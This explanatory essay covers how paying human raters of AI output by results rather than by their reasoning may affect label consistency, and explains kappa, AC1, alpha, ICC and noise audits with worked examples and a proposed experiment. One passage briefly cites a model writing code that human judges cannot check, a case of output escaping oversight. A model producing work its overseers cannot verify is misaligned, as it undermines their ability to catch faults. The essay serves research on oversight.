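# Outcome-Based Incentives and the Consistency of Human Labels for AI

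## Labels, raters and two ways of judging a rater's work

Companies that build AI systems pay people to judge what the systems produce, and they use these judgments, called labels, to train the next version or test the current one. Anyone who gives labels is a rater, whether the job title is annotator, grader or expert reviewer. In a typical task, a doctor reads a question that someone typed into a chatbot, such as whether two medicines are safe to take together, and marks the better of two answers. Her choice is a label. A label can also be a category, such as "harmful", or a score.

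Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ClinAlign*, ran this task on a large scale. They had three physicians independently judge each of 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions. All three agreed on 55.2% of the pairs. On the rest they split two to one, and the majority's choice became the label. An AI model then drafted grading criteria that fitted the labels, physicians corrected the drafts, and the researchers trained a small language model on the result. Its score on HealthBench-Hard, a difficult test of conversations about health, rose from 5.2% to 22.9%.

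The managers of such a project could evaluate a doctor in two ways. They could ask her to write down why she preferred one answer and have a senior colleague grade her reasons, for example on whether she noticed the missing dose or checked for an interaction. Or they could ignore her reasons, train a model on her labels, and pay her more the better the model scores. Lyu and colleagues did neither and paid $24 an hour.

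A doctor has a fair idea of how to earn a good mark when a colleague grades her reasons. If her fee depends on the model's score instead, she has to guess which choices will raise a number that more than a hundred other physicians also influence. This guessing may affect the labels, so that doctors paid this way agree less with one another or with their own earlier judgments.

### What developers do with labels

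Many labels are used to train reward models, the scoring functions used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). As Halpern (2026) describes RLHF in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people evaluate a model's outputs and the developer trains the reward model on their evaluations. The reward model then scores far more answers than people could read, and training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. The raters' mistakes carry over into those scores. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) warn in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that errors people make under time pressure end up trained into the system, which is then rewarded for looking good. Inconsistency causes a different problem. If one doctor prefers the cautious answer and another the direct one, the reward model gets contradictory evidence and learns a weaker preference than either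 doctor holds.

Safety classifiers, programs that sort requests or outputs into allowed and forbidden, also learn their boundary from labels. If one rater labels a request allowed and another labels a nearly identical one forbidden, the classifier has no clear boundary to learn.

In a test set, the labels are the standard for measuring a model. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that the physicians who graded model answers for HealthBench disagreed on 22.5% of cases. No model can agree with both physicians on those cases, so their disagreement limits the agreement any model can reach.

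Red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to make a model misbehave to find its faults, also depends on labels. Someone has to judge whether each attempt worked, for example whether the model gave usable instructions for something dangerous or a paragraph too vague to help anyone. A strict grader and a lenient one can report quite different failure rates for the same hundred attempts. If different graders judge two versions of a model, the developer may therefore mistake the effect of the graders for a change in the model.

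Not every label is human. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes a method in which one AI system judges another's outputs by written rules, replacing or supplementing the human raters. People still catch things that models miss, though. Shi and colleagues put 3,957 safety-related questions to committees of three raters and to AI models. The committees answered 62.5% correctly and the model Sonnet 65.3%, but on 12.7% of the questions the committee was right and Sonnet was wrong. (Finding those questions without knowing the answers is another matter, and the methods the researchers tried gained little on average.)

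The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, has made the neglect of this human side the subject of a 2026 argument. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that human judgments enter at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing finished systems, and that their cognitive and social properties nevertheless remain "strikingly under-examined". They want research on five bottlenecks:

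- biased and context-sensitive judgment
- plural and contested values
- limited attention and throughput
- limited counterfactual reasoning
- the difficulty of checking work that exceeds the checker's expertise

In a related workshop proposal, *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, several of the same researchers ask what human feedback measures, since irrelevant alternatives shift people's preferences and people often stop searching once an answer seems good enough.

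The way an employer evaluates raters, though not one of the five items, plausibly affects some of them, above all attention, because people tend to put their effort into what somebody checks.

### Process, outcome and hybrid accountability

Psychologists call the two ways of evaluating the doctor process accountability and outcome accountability. Under process accountability, people answer for the quality of their reasoning, whatever the result, while under outcome accountability they answer only for how the judgment turns out. Under hybrid accountability, they answer for both, with a stated weight on each.

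Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, had to turn these definitions into actual scores for a ten-month forecasting tournament. Forecasters gave probabilities for world events and could write a justification for each. For those under outcome accountability only accuracy counted. The researchers measured it with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. A forecaster who gives an event a 75% chance, and its failure 25%, scores

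$$(1-0.75)^2 + (0-0.25)^2 = 0.125$$

if the event occurs. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

Half of the process score came from other trained forecasters, about eleven on average, who rated each written justification from one to five. The other half was based on habits associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating a forecast often and linking to sources. Forecasters under hybrid accountability were told that accuracy and process would count equally.

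The reviewers' grades are themselves human judgments, and Chang and colleagues had to correct them because some reviewers were harsher than others. A company that grades its raters' rationales (their written reasons for their labels) adds a second set of human judgments, which can be as inconsistent as the labels.

Process accountability also varies in strictness. An employer may prescribe every step, or people may know only that someone will read their reasons. The difference could matter a good deal for consistency, because a shared checklist may by itself make doctors agree more, regardless of who grades them or on what.

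Both kinds of evaluation have decent arguments behind them. Chang and colleagues told forecasters under process accountability that bad luck on a question would not hurt their scores, and a rater whose labels happen to feed a badly run training job might like the same assurance. On the other side, AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. A well-argued rationale for accepting broken code is of very little use, and a reviewer who also only reads the code may not spot the fault. The experimental results are also mixed. Outcome accountability produced the more accurate forecasts in the tournament, but *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) found that process accountability improved judgment in simple tasks, though not in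 more complex ones.

### What counts as an outcome

An employer who wants to judge raters by results has to choose a measurable result to use as the outcome, because a preference between two chatbot answers can't be checked against an event the way a forecast can. People in the field use the word "outcome" for at least four such results.

One way to judge a rater's work is to mix gold questions, which have a trusted answer, into her ordinary work and count how many she gets right. Her score depends only on her own answers and can be ready within seconds, but it is only as reliable as the gold answers. Shi and colleagues accepted datasets for their study if at least 90% of the reference answers were correct. That threshold is sensible for research, but it would still allow a careful rater to be marked wrong on up to one question in ten. Gold questions are also unavailable where human judgment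 is most valuable, which is where nobody has a trusted answer. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) discussed a scheme in which people judge debates between AI systems, and observed that developers who had an independent source of truth would simply train on it.

Agreement with other raters can be measured without an answer key, and Irving and Askell list it as a possible way to identify good judges. But a rater whose pay depends on agreement does best by predicting what the others will say. That should make labels more consistent, whether or not it makes them more accurate. The pairs that Lyu and colleagues used already had labels from earlier raters, mostly ordinary users, and the physicians matched those labels only 60 to 64% of the time. A physician paid to agree with those earlier raters would have had a reason to set aside her medical judgment on more than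 a third of the pairs.

Downstream performance is how well a model does after a developer has trained or selected it with the labels. Of the four, it is the closest to what the developer wants, but raters have the least control over it. In a pilot study, Lyu and colleagues trained a model on answers that another AI had written to fit physicians' grading criteria. The model's score on the training questions rose from 41.3% to about 52%, but its score on new questions fluctuated without lasting improvement. The researchers blamed the training method and changed it. If the physicians' fees had depended on improvement on the new questions, the physicians would have earned almost nothing, even though their criteria may have been good.

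A company may also reward a red-teamer when her attack makes a model misbehave. That outcome measures the attempt rather than any label, but someone still has to label the attempt a success or a failure. If the red-teamer has a say in that label, she has a financial incentive to call it a success, and so does every colleague paid on the same terms. Their labels might agree very well and still be wrong.

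There is no reason to expect these incentives to affect consistency in the same way. Paying raters for agreement rewards uniformity directly, whereas paying them for downstream performance gives them a reason to do better without showing them how, so different raters may well try different things. An experiment with gold questions is therefore weak evidence about the effect of paying raters by a model's later score, even if both are called outcome accountability.

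### Bias, noise and the question

Three raters score the same answer on a ten-point scale and give it 4, 6 and 8. Suppose the right score is 7. Their average is 6, one point too low, and that shared error is bias: it remains after averaging, and a thousand more raters like these would still land near 6. The spread of the scores around 6 is noise, unwanted variation in judgments of the same item. For squared errors the two add up exactly:

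$$\frac{(4-7)^2+(6-7)^2+(8-7)^2}{3} \;=\; (6-7)^2 \;+\; \frac{(4-6)^2+(6-6)^2+(8-6)^2}{3}$$

The left side is the average squared error, about 3.67. On the right, bias contributes 1 and noise about 2.67. If pay for agreement brought all three raters to 4, the labels would be perfectly consistent and the noise would be zero, but the average squared error would rise to 9.

Averaging over many raters removes most of the noise, but developers seldom have many raters for one item. HealthBench has a median of two physicians per case.

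The definition includes the word "unwanted" because variation counts as noise only where raters are supposed to be applying the same standard to the same thing. Some questions have no single right score because raters bring different values to them, and Halpern treats combining those values fairly as a central problem of alignment. If two people disagree over whether an answer is too blunt, an incentive that makes them agree removes information the developer may need.

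Noise also has different sources, which Borgohain and Mariathas describe with terms from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues. If the rater who gave the 4 is harsh with every answer, that is level noise. If she is harsh only with answers that recommend treatment at home, that is pattern noise. If she gives the same answer a 4 today and a 6 next month, that is occasion noise. Level and pattern noise show up as inter-rater variability, the differences between raters who judge the same items. Occasion noise is intra-rater variability, the differences between one rater's judgments of the same item at different times. HealthBench has only one judgment per physician per case, so nobody can separate pattern noise from occasion noise in its data.

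The question is whether outcome accountability increases inter-rater variability, intra-rater variability or both, compared with process accountability. A direct test would randomly assign raters to one of the two kinds of accountability, give everyone the same items and show some of the items twice. The repeats are needed because a rater who becomes less consistent from day to day will also differ more from other raters in any one session. Without repeats, a rise in disagreement between raters could come from either kind of variability.

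Much of the research on accountability did not measure consistency. Chang and colleagues mainly measured accuracy, and in the earlier laboratory studies they describe, people judged other people's attitudes or negotiated agreements. Accuracy can improve while noise gets worse. For example, raters who give 3, 4 and 5 to an answer that deserves a 7 are fairly consistent, but their average squared error is about 9.67. If a new incentive moves their scores to 5, 7 and 9, the error falls to about 2.67, although the noise, measured as variance, has quadrupled.

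## How variation between raters is measured

If two raters each pick the better answer in the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers and make the same choice in 73 pairs, their raw agreement is 73%. Part of this agreement is due to chance, because two people who chose by tossing coins would still agree on about half the pairs.

### Agreement beyond chance

The psychologist Jacob Cohen published a correction for this luck in 1960. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, lists Cohen's kappa among the earliest and most widely used measures of agreement. The formula is

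$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement to expect if both raters labelled at random but used each label as often as they really did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. If each rater picks the first answer half the time, then $P_e = 0.5^2 + 0.5^2 = 0.5$, and 73% agreement gives

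$$\kappa = \frac{0.73 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.46$$

The raters have covered a little under half the distance from coin tossing to perfect agreement.

Now suppose two raters check 1,000 outputs for harmful content. Each flags 50 of them, and they agree on 930.

| | Rater B flags | Rater B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A flags | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| Rater A does not flag | 35 | 915 | 950 |
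| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Their raw agreement of 93% looks much better than 73%, but kappa is lower:

$$P_e = 0.05^2 + 0.95^2 = 0.905, \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.93 - 0.905}{1 - 0.905} \approx 0.26$$

Two people who each flagged 50 of the 1,000 outputs at random would agree on about 905, nearly always because neither had flagged the output. Real raters could therefore agree on at most about 95 more outputs than chance would predict, and these two agreed on only 25 more. The table shows a more direct reason for worry, since rater B flags only 15 of the 50 outputs that rater A considers harmful.

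Statisticians call this combination of high raw agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of AI harms that people describe on social media, includes an extreme case. Two annotators checked samples of a system's output, most of which was correct. Kappa fell to 0.000 on some samples because one annotator had given every item the more common label. When one rater gives every item the same label, observed and expected agreement are equal, whatever labels the other rater chooses.

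The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed a different chance term in a coefficient called AC1. As *Labeling Free-text Data using Language Model Ensembles* (2025) sets it out, AC1 has the same form as kappa, but the expected agreement is

$$P_e^* = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j(1-p_j)$$

where $k$ is the number of possible labels and $p_j$ is the share of all ratings that went to label $j$. For the harmful outputs this comes to $2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$, and

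$$AC1 = \frac{0.93 - 0.095}{1 - 0.095} \approx 0.92$$

For the balanced pairs, AC1 is 0.46, the same as kappa. The two coefficients diverge as one label becomes rare, because kappa's chance term rises towards 1 while Gwet's falls towards 0. With two labels, Gwet's term cannot exceed 0.5, which he considered the right upper limit, according to *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*. His view has some merit. A rater who leaves a soup recipe unflagged is hardly guessing, so it seems wrong to attribute her agreement with a colleague to chance.

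The choice between kappa and AC1 matters with real data. For *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026), a study of a protest by users of the AI model GPT-4o, two coders checked 1,482 posts for ten themes, several of them rare. They agreed on 94.9% of the labels on average, with an AC1 of 0.93 and a kappa of about 0.51. The choice can also change which pair of raters appears to agree more. In the personality-disorder study that compared the two coefficients, one pair of clinicians had a lower kappa than another pair (0.600 against 0.737) but a higher AC1 (0.840 against 0.820).

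Researchers have not agreed on which coefficient to use. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) describes simulations by Konstantinidis, Le and Gao in which AC1 varied less than kappa from sample to sample, an advantage when samples are small and one label is rare. It also reports Vach and Gerke's objection that AC1 uses a different model of chance and measures something different, rather than repairing kappa. For the same reason, *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying to AC1 the verbal scale that researchers use for kappa, which runs from "poor" to "almost perfect".

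Neither AC1 nor kappa is enough by itself for safety labels. Two raters who never flag anything have an AC1 of 1, although they may have missed every harmful output. Kappa depends on how often raters flag, which is a weakness when comparing incentives. If a new pay scheme led both raters to flag 20% of outputs instead of 5%, and they still agreed on 93%, kappa would rise from 0.26 to 0.78. A developer also needs the counts in the table to understand what happened.

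### More raters, missing labels and numerical scores

Cohen's kappa is for two raters who label every item. A labelling project may have forty raters who each see a few hundred items, with two labels on some items and five on others. A version by the statistician Joseph Fleiss allows more raters, but it requires the same number of labels for every item. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, has neither restriction. It starts from disagreement:

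$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the average disagreement between labels that different raters gave to the same item, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between labels drawn at random from the whole pool. An item with three labels contributes three comparisons to $D_o$, and an item with only one contributes none, so alpha can be computed even when some labels are missing. *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha Reliability* (2021) adds that alpha works for small samples and any type of scale.

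With two raters and unordered labels, alpha is usually close to kappa, and for the 1,000 outputs above it is also 0.26. The two are not quite equivalent in this case, although James says they are, because alpha estimates chance agreement from the raters' pooled labels and kappa from each rater's own rate. If A flags 100 of 1,000 outputs and B flags the same 100 plus 200 more, kappa is 0.41 and alpha is 0.38. Kappa is higher because using the raters' separate rates gives a lower estimate of chance agreement.

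Alpha is most useful when labels have an order. For example, two raters grade four answers for severity from 1 to 4 and agree on the first three. On the last answer, the first rater gives a 4 and the second gives a 3. If every mismatch counts the same, alpha is 0.70, and it would still be 0.70 if the second rater had given a 1. If disagreement is measured as the squared difference between the grades, alpha is 0.89 when the second rater gives a 3 and 0.11 when the second rater gives a 1. Researchers have to choose how to measure disagreement in advance, and *krippendorffsalpha*, a free software package, lets them define their own measure.

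For numerical scores, such as helpfulness from 1 to 10, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). It is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the items:

$$ICC = \frac{V_{items}}{V_{items} + V_{raters} + V_{rest}}$$

Suppose one rater scores three answers 2, 4 and 6, and a more generous colleague scores them 5, 7 and 9. The estimated variance is 4 for the items, 4.5 for the raters and 0 for the rest, so the ICC is $4/8.5 \approx 0.47$. Another version of the ICC, which measures only consistency, leaves out $V_{raters}$ and equals 1. The right version depends on how the developer uses the scores. A constant gap of three points is harmless if the developer only wants to know which answer each rater ranked highest, but it matters a good deal if the developer won't release a model that scores below 7. Other versions measure the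 reliability of an average over several raters, which is higher than that of a single rater.

The ICC also depends on how much the items differ. If the three answers had been more alike, with a variance of 1 instead of 4, the same two raters with the same gap would have had an ICC of 0.18. A lower ICC can therefore result from more similar items rather than less consistent raters, just as a lower kappa can result from rarer labels.

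### The noise audit

A noise audit that includes repeated judgments can show whether raters disagree with one another or judge the same item differently at different times, which a single coefficient can't show. Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein recommend noise audits in their 2021 book *Noise*.

In *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About 'Noise'*, Kahneman described to Nesterak how an organisation can measure variation between raters. It gives the same realistic cases to employees who do interchangeable work, asks each for a precise answer, such as a sum of money, and measures how much the answers differ. Nobody needs to know the correct answer. Executives at one insurance company expected the underwriters' figures to vary by about 10%, but they varied by about 55%.

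The accounting starts from the rule that mean squared error is squared bias plus squared noise, which the scores of 4, 6 and 8 illustrated earlier. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, apply it to cancer doctors who outline tumours, and divide the noise further:

$$\text{noise}^2 = \text{level noise}^2 + \text{pattern noise}^2$$

Each kind of noise is measured as a standard deviation, so the kinds are combined by adding their squares. Pattern noise, which comes from a rater's reactions to particular items, includes occasion noise in this scheme. With repeated ratings of the same items, a researcher can separate occasion noise from the stable pattern, which is the part of a rater's reactions that persists over time.

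In the table below, three raters score four answers for severity on a ten-point scale, then score them again two weeks later. Each cell shows the first score followed by the second.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 2 |
| Answer 2 | 2, 2 | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 4 |
| Answer 3 | 7, 5 | 4, 4 | 7, 9 | 6 |
| Answer 4 | 5, 7 | 10, 10 | 9, 7 | 8 |
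| Average | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

The total noise is the spread of the scores around the average score for the same answer. Over all 24 scores, the mean squared distance from these averages is $56/24 \approx 2.33$. The differences between the answers themselves, from 2 to 8, are real and do not count as noise.

The bottom row gives the level noise. The raters' averages are 4, 5 and 6, and the overall average is 5, so the squared level noise is $(1+0+1)/3 \approx 0.67$.

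The stable pattern appears in the gaps between each rater's average score for an answer and the expected score, which is the answer's average plus the rater's usual offset. Rater B's offset is zero, so her expected score for answer 4 is 8, but she gives it a 10 both times. Her expected score for answer 3 is 6, but she gives it a 4. Rater A is usually one point low, so his expected score for answer 3 is 5, but his two scores average 6. The mean of the squared gaps over the twelve combinations of rater and answer is $16/12 \approx 1.33$.

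What remains is the distance from each score to the rater's own average for that answer. Eight scores are one point away and the other sixteen are not away at all, so the squared occasion noise is $8/24 \approx 0.33$. The parts add up:

$$0.67 + 1.33 + 0.33 = 2.33$$

If the right score for every answer were one point above the raters' average, the squared bias would be 1 and the mean squared error would be 3.33.

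With only the first score in each cell, the raters' averages are still 4, 5 and 6, the total is still 2.33 and the level noise is still 0.67, but the remaining 1.67 can't be broken down further. The twelve scores could have come from three raters who would repeat every score exactly or from three who would score quite differently tomorrow. No statistical method can distinguish these two cases from one score per cell.

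These figures describe only the raters and answers in the table. To estimate noise across the whole pool of raters, a company has to correct for the small numbers of raters and answers. A standard analysis of variance then gives 0.33 for level noise, 2.33 for stable pattern noise and 0.67 for occasion noise. Level noise shrinks because four answers are too few for a rater's odd reactions to cancel out in her average. With so few raters and answers, even the corrected figures are very rough.

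*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) reports an audit of this kind on test questions for AI. In the larger part of the audit, 244 online workers labelled 2,000 sentences as plausible or implausible, with five labels per sentence. No worker saw a sentence twice, so the audit could not separate occasion noise from the remaining variation.

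Kejriwal and colleagues also found a problem with one formula for pattern noise, which takes the spread of the average labels across items. If everyone agrees that 60 of 100 sentences are plausible and 40 are not, that formula gives a pattern noise of 0.49, although there is no disagreement. They therefore added a version based on how much the disagreement varies from one item to the next. This version is zero under perfect agreement, but it is also zero if raters split three to two on every item, which the researchers acknowledge as a possible problem. It seems safer to set aside each item's average before counting anything as noise, as in the table above.

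### Asking the same rater twice

Medical researchers routinely use test-retest measurement. In *Intra and Inter-Rater Variability in the Interpretation of White Blood Cell Scintigraphy*, three readers checked scans of artificial hips and knees for infection, then read the same scans again. This let the researchers compare the readers with one another and each reader's first readings with their second.

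When the label is a simple choice between two options, the two comparisons fit together exactly. Suppose that on a given item one rater chooses the first option with probability $p_1$ and another with probability $p_2$, and that each judgment is made afresh. A rater then contradicts herself on a repeat with probability $2p(1-p)$, and the chance that the two raters disagree is

$$p_1(1-p_2) + p_2(1-p_1) = \big[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,\big] + (p_1-p_2)^2$$

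The expression in square brackets is the average rate at which the two raters contradict themselves, and the last term is the stable difference between them. If raters disagree with each other on 27% of pairs and with their own earlier choices on 10%, occasion noise accounts for 10 of the 27 percentage points and stable differences for the other 17. If they also disagreed with themselves on 27% of pairs, there would be no stable differences between them, so training them to a common standard would waste money.

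The weak point is the assumption that the rater judges the item afresh the second time. If she remembers her first answer, she may repeat it to seem consistent, and her occasion noise will then look smaller than it is. A long gap reduces this problem but leaves time for her standards to change for good reasons, such as learning more about the subject, so a gap of two weeks is a compromise.

A second round of labeling sometimes measures something different from the first. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) used a dataset in which four annotators judged, for 500 pairs of sentences, whether one followed from the other, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same annotators judged whether the collected labels and reasons were valid, without knowing whose they were. This usefully checks whether people still accept their own reasoning, but accepting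 a label on reading it is easier than reaching it again without seeing it.

Chew and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates how much of the variation in errors is associated with items, annotators and rounds. An error is any label that differs from the consensus, so a lone annotator who was right counts as wrong. On the model's log-odds scale, errors varied with a standard deviation of 0.74 across items, 0.30 across annotators and 0.22 across rounds.

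(For probability judgments, psychologists often measure scatter instead, the variation in one person's judgments that is unrelated to whether the judged event is true.)

### Agreement is not accuracy

None of these measures can detect a mistake that all the raters share. If three raters check a chatbot's advice on drug doses against the same outdated leaflet, their raw agreement is 100%, and kappa, alpha and the ICC are all 1. A noise audit also finds no noise, even if the company repeats every item.

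Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, compare raters who are consistent but wrong to a team in a shooting arcade whose shots all land close together but away from the bull's-eye. When an answer has a single right score, disagreement proves that at least one rater is wrong, but raters can also agree on a wrong score.

James lists oversimplified or biased guidelines among the causes of high agreement, and notes that tight deadlines may also raise agreement because hurried raters fall back on superficial judgments. An incentive could likewise raise agreement without making labels more accurate, for example if raters learn that choosing the longer answer protects their bonus.

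Low agreement can also have more than one cause. Chew and colleagues distinguish raters who apply a shared standard unreliably from raters who consistently apply different standards. A noise audit counts both kinds of disagreement as noise, unless whoever runs it decides beforehand that the differences in standards are legitimate.

### A test of two evaluation schemes

A company could use these tools to directly compare outcome accountability with process accountability. It would need raters and a few hundred items from its ordinary work.

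Raters are randomly assigned to be paid by results or evaluated on their process. If they chose for themselves, confident people might prefer payment by results, and the groups could then differ because of who is in them. Both groups get the same guidelines, training and expected earnings. Both should also write rationales, although only the process group is graded on them. Otherwise a difference between the groups might come from writing rationales rather than from how the raters are evaluated.

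Each rater then labels the same 500 items, because kappa and the ICC depend on the mix of items. The items should also resemble real work. *Noise in judicial decision-making* criticizes earlier audits of judges for using short invented cases with nothing at stake. It instead uses a Polish judicial exam with a six-and-a-half-hour sentencing task, on which careers depended.

Two weeks later, the raters get a tenth of the items again, unannounced and mixed in with new ones. They should have had feedback under their incentive scheme before they give the labels that the company compares, since an incentive they haven't yet experienced is unlikely to change much. Fifty repeats per rater are enough for a rough estimate of how often she contradicts herself.

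The company can now estimate level, pattern and occasion noise separately in each group and compare them. The comparison is useful because incentives could add noise in different ways, which need different remedies. If raters under outcome accountability each settle on their own theory of what earns the bonus, the stable differences between them (level and pattern noise) will grow, but each rater will stay self-consistent. If they instead change their approach after every piece of feedback, they will contradict themselves more often on repeated items, which raises occasion noise.

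To check accuracy separately, the company should score both groups against trusted answers that didn't affect either group's pay. These could come from specialists who worked independently or, where the items are programs, from running the code. If the outcome group had earned bonuses on the same answer key, a higher score might only mean that its members had learned the key, including its mistakes.

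If the company pays raters by downstream performance and trains one model on the outcome group's pooled labels, every rater in the group gets the same feedback, and one unlucky training run could affect them all. The company would do better to split the group into several teams and train a model for each. The number of teams then matters as well as the number of raters.

### Why the number of raters matters more than the number of labels

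Suppose each group has 20 raters and each rater repeats 50 items, for 1,000 repeats per group. The outcome raters contradict themselves on 22.5% of repeats and the process raters on 17.5%, a difference of five points. If an analyst treats all 2,000 repeats as independent observations, the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 3.5 points, so the difference appears statistically significant.

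But the repeats are not independent, because some people are simply less consistent than others. Suppose the raters' true rates of self-contradiction have a standard deviation of 8 percentage points. Each group's average then depends heavily on which 20 people happened to be in it. With the variation between raters included, the variance of a group's average is approximately

$$\frac{0.08^2}{20} + \frac{0.20 \times 0.80 - 0.08^2}{1000} \approx 0.00047$$

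and the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about 6 points. The five-point effect could easily be an accident of the assignment.

More labels from the same raters would reduce the margin very little. Even if every rater repeated an unlimited number of items, only the second term would vanish, and the margin would still be about 5 points. Four times as many raters, with 50 repeats each, would cut it to 3 points.

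The versions of the ICC that James describes involve the same choice. Some treat the raters as the only ones of interest, and others treat them as a sample from a larger population. A company that will hire different people next year needs the population version, with confidence intervals that reflect the sampling of raters. It can get these intervals from a mixed-effects model with a term for each rater, or by repeatedly drawing raters at random, with all their labels, and recomputing the result. Neither method works well with only a few raters. For example, the standard deviation of 0.30 between annotators in the study by Chew and colleagues is based on 3,814 judgments but only four annotators.

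## How much raters of AI output disagree, and how much of that is error

Published agreement figures for labels on AI output run from nearly perfect to barely above chance. Some of that range comes from the choice of statistic, since kappa can be far lower than AC1 for the same labels when one label is rare. The figures below can be meaningfully ranked only if they use the same statistic.

### Agreement in recent datasets

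Agreement can be nearly complete when raters check small, specific points. In *MKA* (2026), which tests AI systems on professional tasks, three specialists independently graded the systems' work against a list of pass-or-fail criteria. All three gave the same mark on 99.7% of the criteria, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

Agreement also depends on which items are graded. In *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), two people graded a chatbot's answers in a test of long-term memory. In a random sample, they agreed on 89 of the 96 answers to which both gave a definite grade, and Cohen's kappa was 0.79. On the full set of answers they checked, they agreed on 103 of 120, and kappa was 0.63. If the random sample was part of the full set, they agreed on only 14 of the other 24 answers. Since the same two people graded both sets, the extra answers were probably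 harder to grade.

Comparing two whole pieces of work leaves more room for disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed on about 73% of comparisons, but that figure is now mainly of historical interest. Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, asked professionals to compare work by an AI model with work by a human in their own occupation. A grader's score was 1 if the model's work was better, 0 if the human's was better and 0.5 for a tie. The researchers defined the agreement between two graders as

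$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|$$

where $H_1$ and $H_2$ are the two scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The average was 70.8%. Graders who picked the winner by tossing a coin would get 50%.

Haste probably doesn't explain the disagreement, because the graders took 109 minutes on average the first time they graded a task. They agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. If that pattern holds, agreement will fall as models improve, even if raters are just as careful.

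Numerical scores also vary considerably. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), two annotators' scores were within ten percentage points of each other only 46.7% of the time. The annotators also wrote their own grading criteria for each question, about 11 on average, and any two lists differed by an average of 3.6 items. Annotators who disagree about what a good answer contains will probably score answers differently too.

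Agreement between raters on safety-related judgments can be close to chance. In *But what is your honest answer?* (2025), raters ranked answers by how manipulative they were and judged their correctness. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.12 for one judgment and 0.20 for the other. Where raters had to pick a single option, alpha was near zero, largely because most of them picked the same one. When the researchers dropped four ambiguous question categories, the two higher values rose to 0.17 and 0.23, but the margins of error are wide enough that the increase could be due to chance.

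In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to score the harmfulness of the same 150 requests from 0 to 100. These were requests to a chatbot, not its answers, and the researchers chose mostly borderline ones. Features of the request, such as a danger to children, explained 27% of the variation in scores. Traits of the raters, such as education, politics and experience of online abuse, explained 2.3%, or 6.9% when the model included combinations of traits. Much of the variation is unexplained, and because each person scored each request only once, the data can't show how much of it is error.

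### How often raters contradict themselves

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of how often raters repeat their own judgments. Participants compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal information about them and one without. Ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer as before in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". Some of the other cases may not be full reversals, because participants could also call the answers about the same.

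If ties are ignored, 68% is what one would expect from a person who picks her usual favourite 80% of the time, since

$$0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.68$$

Two such people with the same favourite would agree with each other on only 68% of pairs, even with no lasting difference of opinion. That is a lot of noise for pairs that the researchers selected because the answers differed substantially. But there were only ten participants, and even if all 75 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about 11 points. The participants also judged what suited them personally, whereas professional raters apply someone else's guidelines.

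The researchers responded by keeping only the "much better" judgments for their main tests, which left 291 of 821. This removed the least stable labels, but also those that accurately expressed a mild preference.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched existing data for cases where the same person had rated similar items. In PRISM, a dataset of scores that people from many countries gave to chatbot replies, they found 683 pairs of nearly identical items. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 136 of these pairs (20%).

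Researchers compared scores for similarly worded requests in the PluriHarms data. They judged that three pairs of requests asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the ratings on those pairs differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help in overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The paper's broader figure of 35.7% inconsistent ratings is less useful because it includes four pairs that the researchers themselves say should have received different scores.

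### Causes of disagreement and the data that would separate them

Two raters can disagree on a label for quite different reasons. The table lists six causes and the data that would help identify each.

| Cause | Example | Useful data |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A rater clicks the wrong button | A chance to review her label, which she then corrects |
| Unclear instructions | One rater takes "helpful" to mean informative, another takes it to mean comforting | Interviews about what the words mean, or clearer instructions for a random half of the raters |
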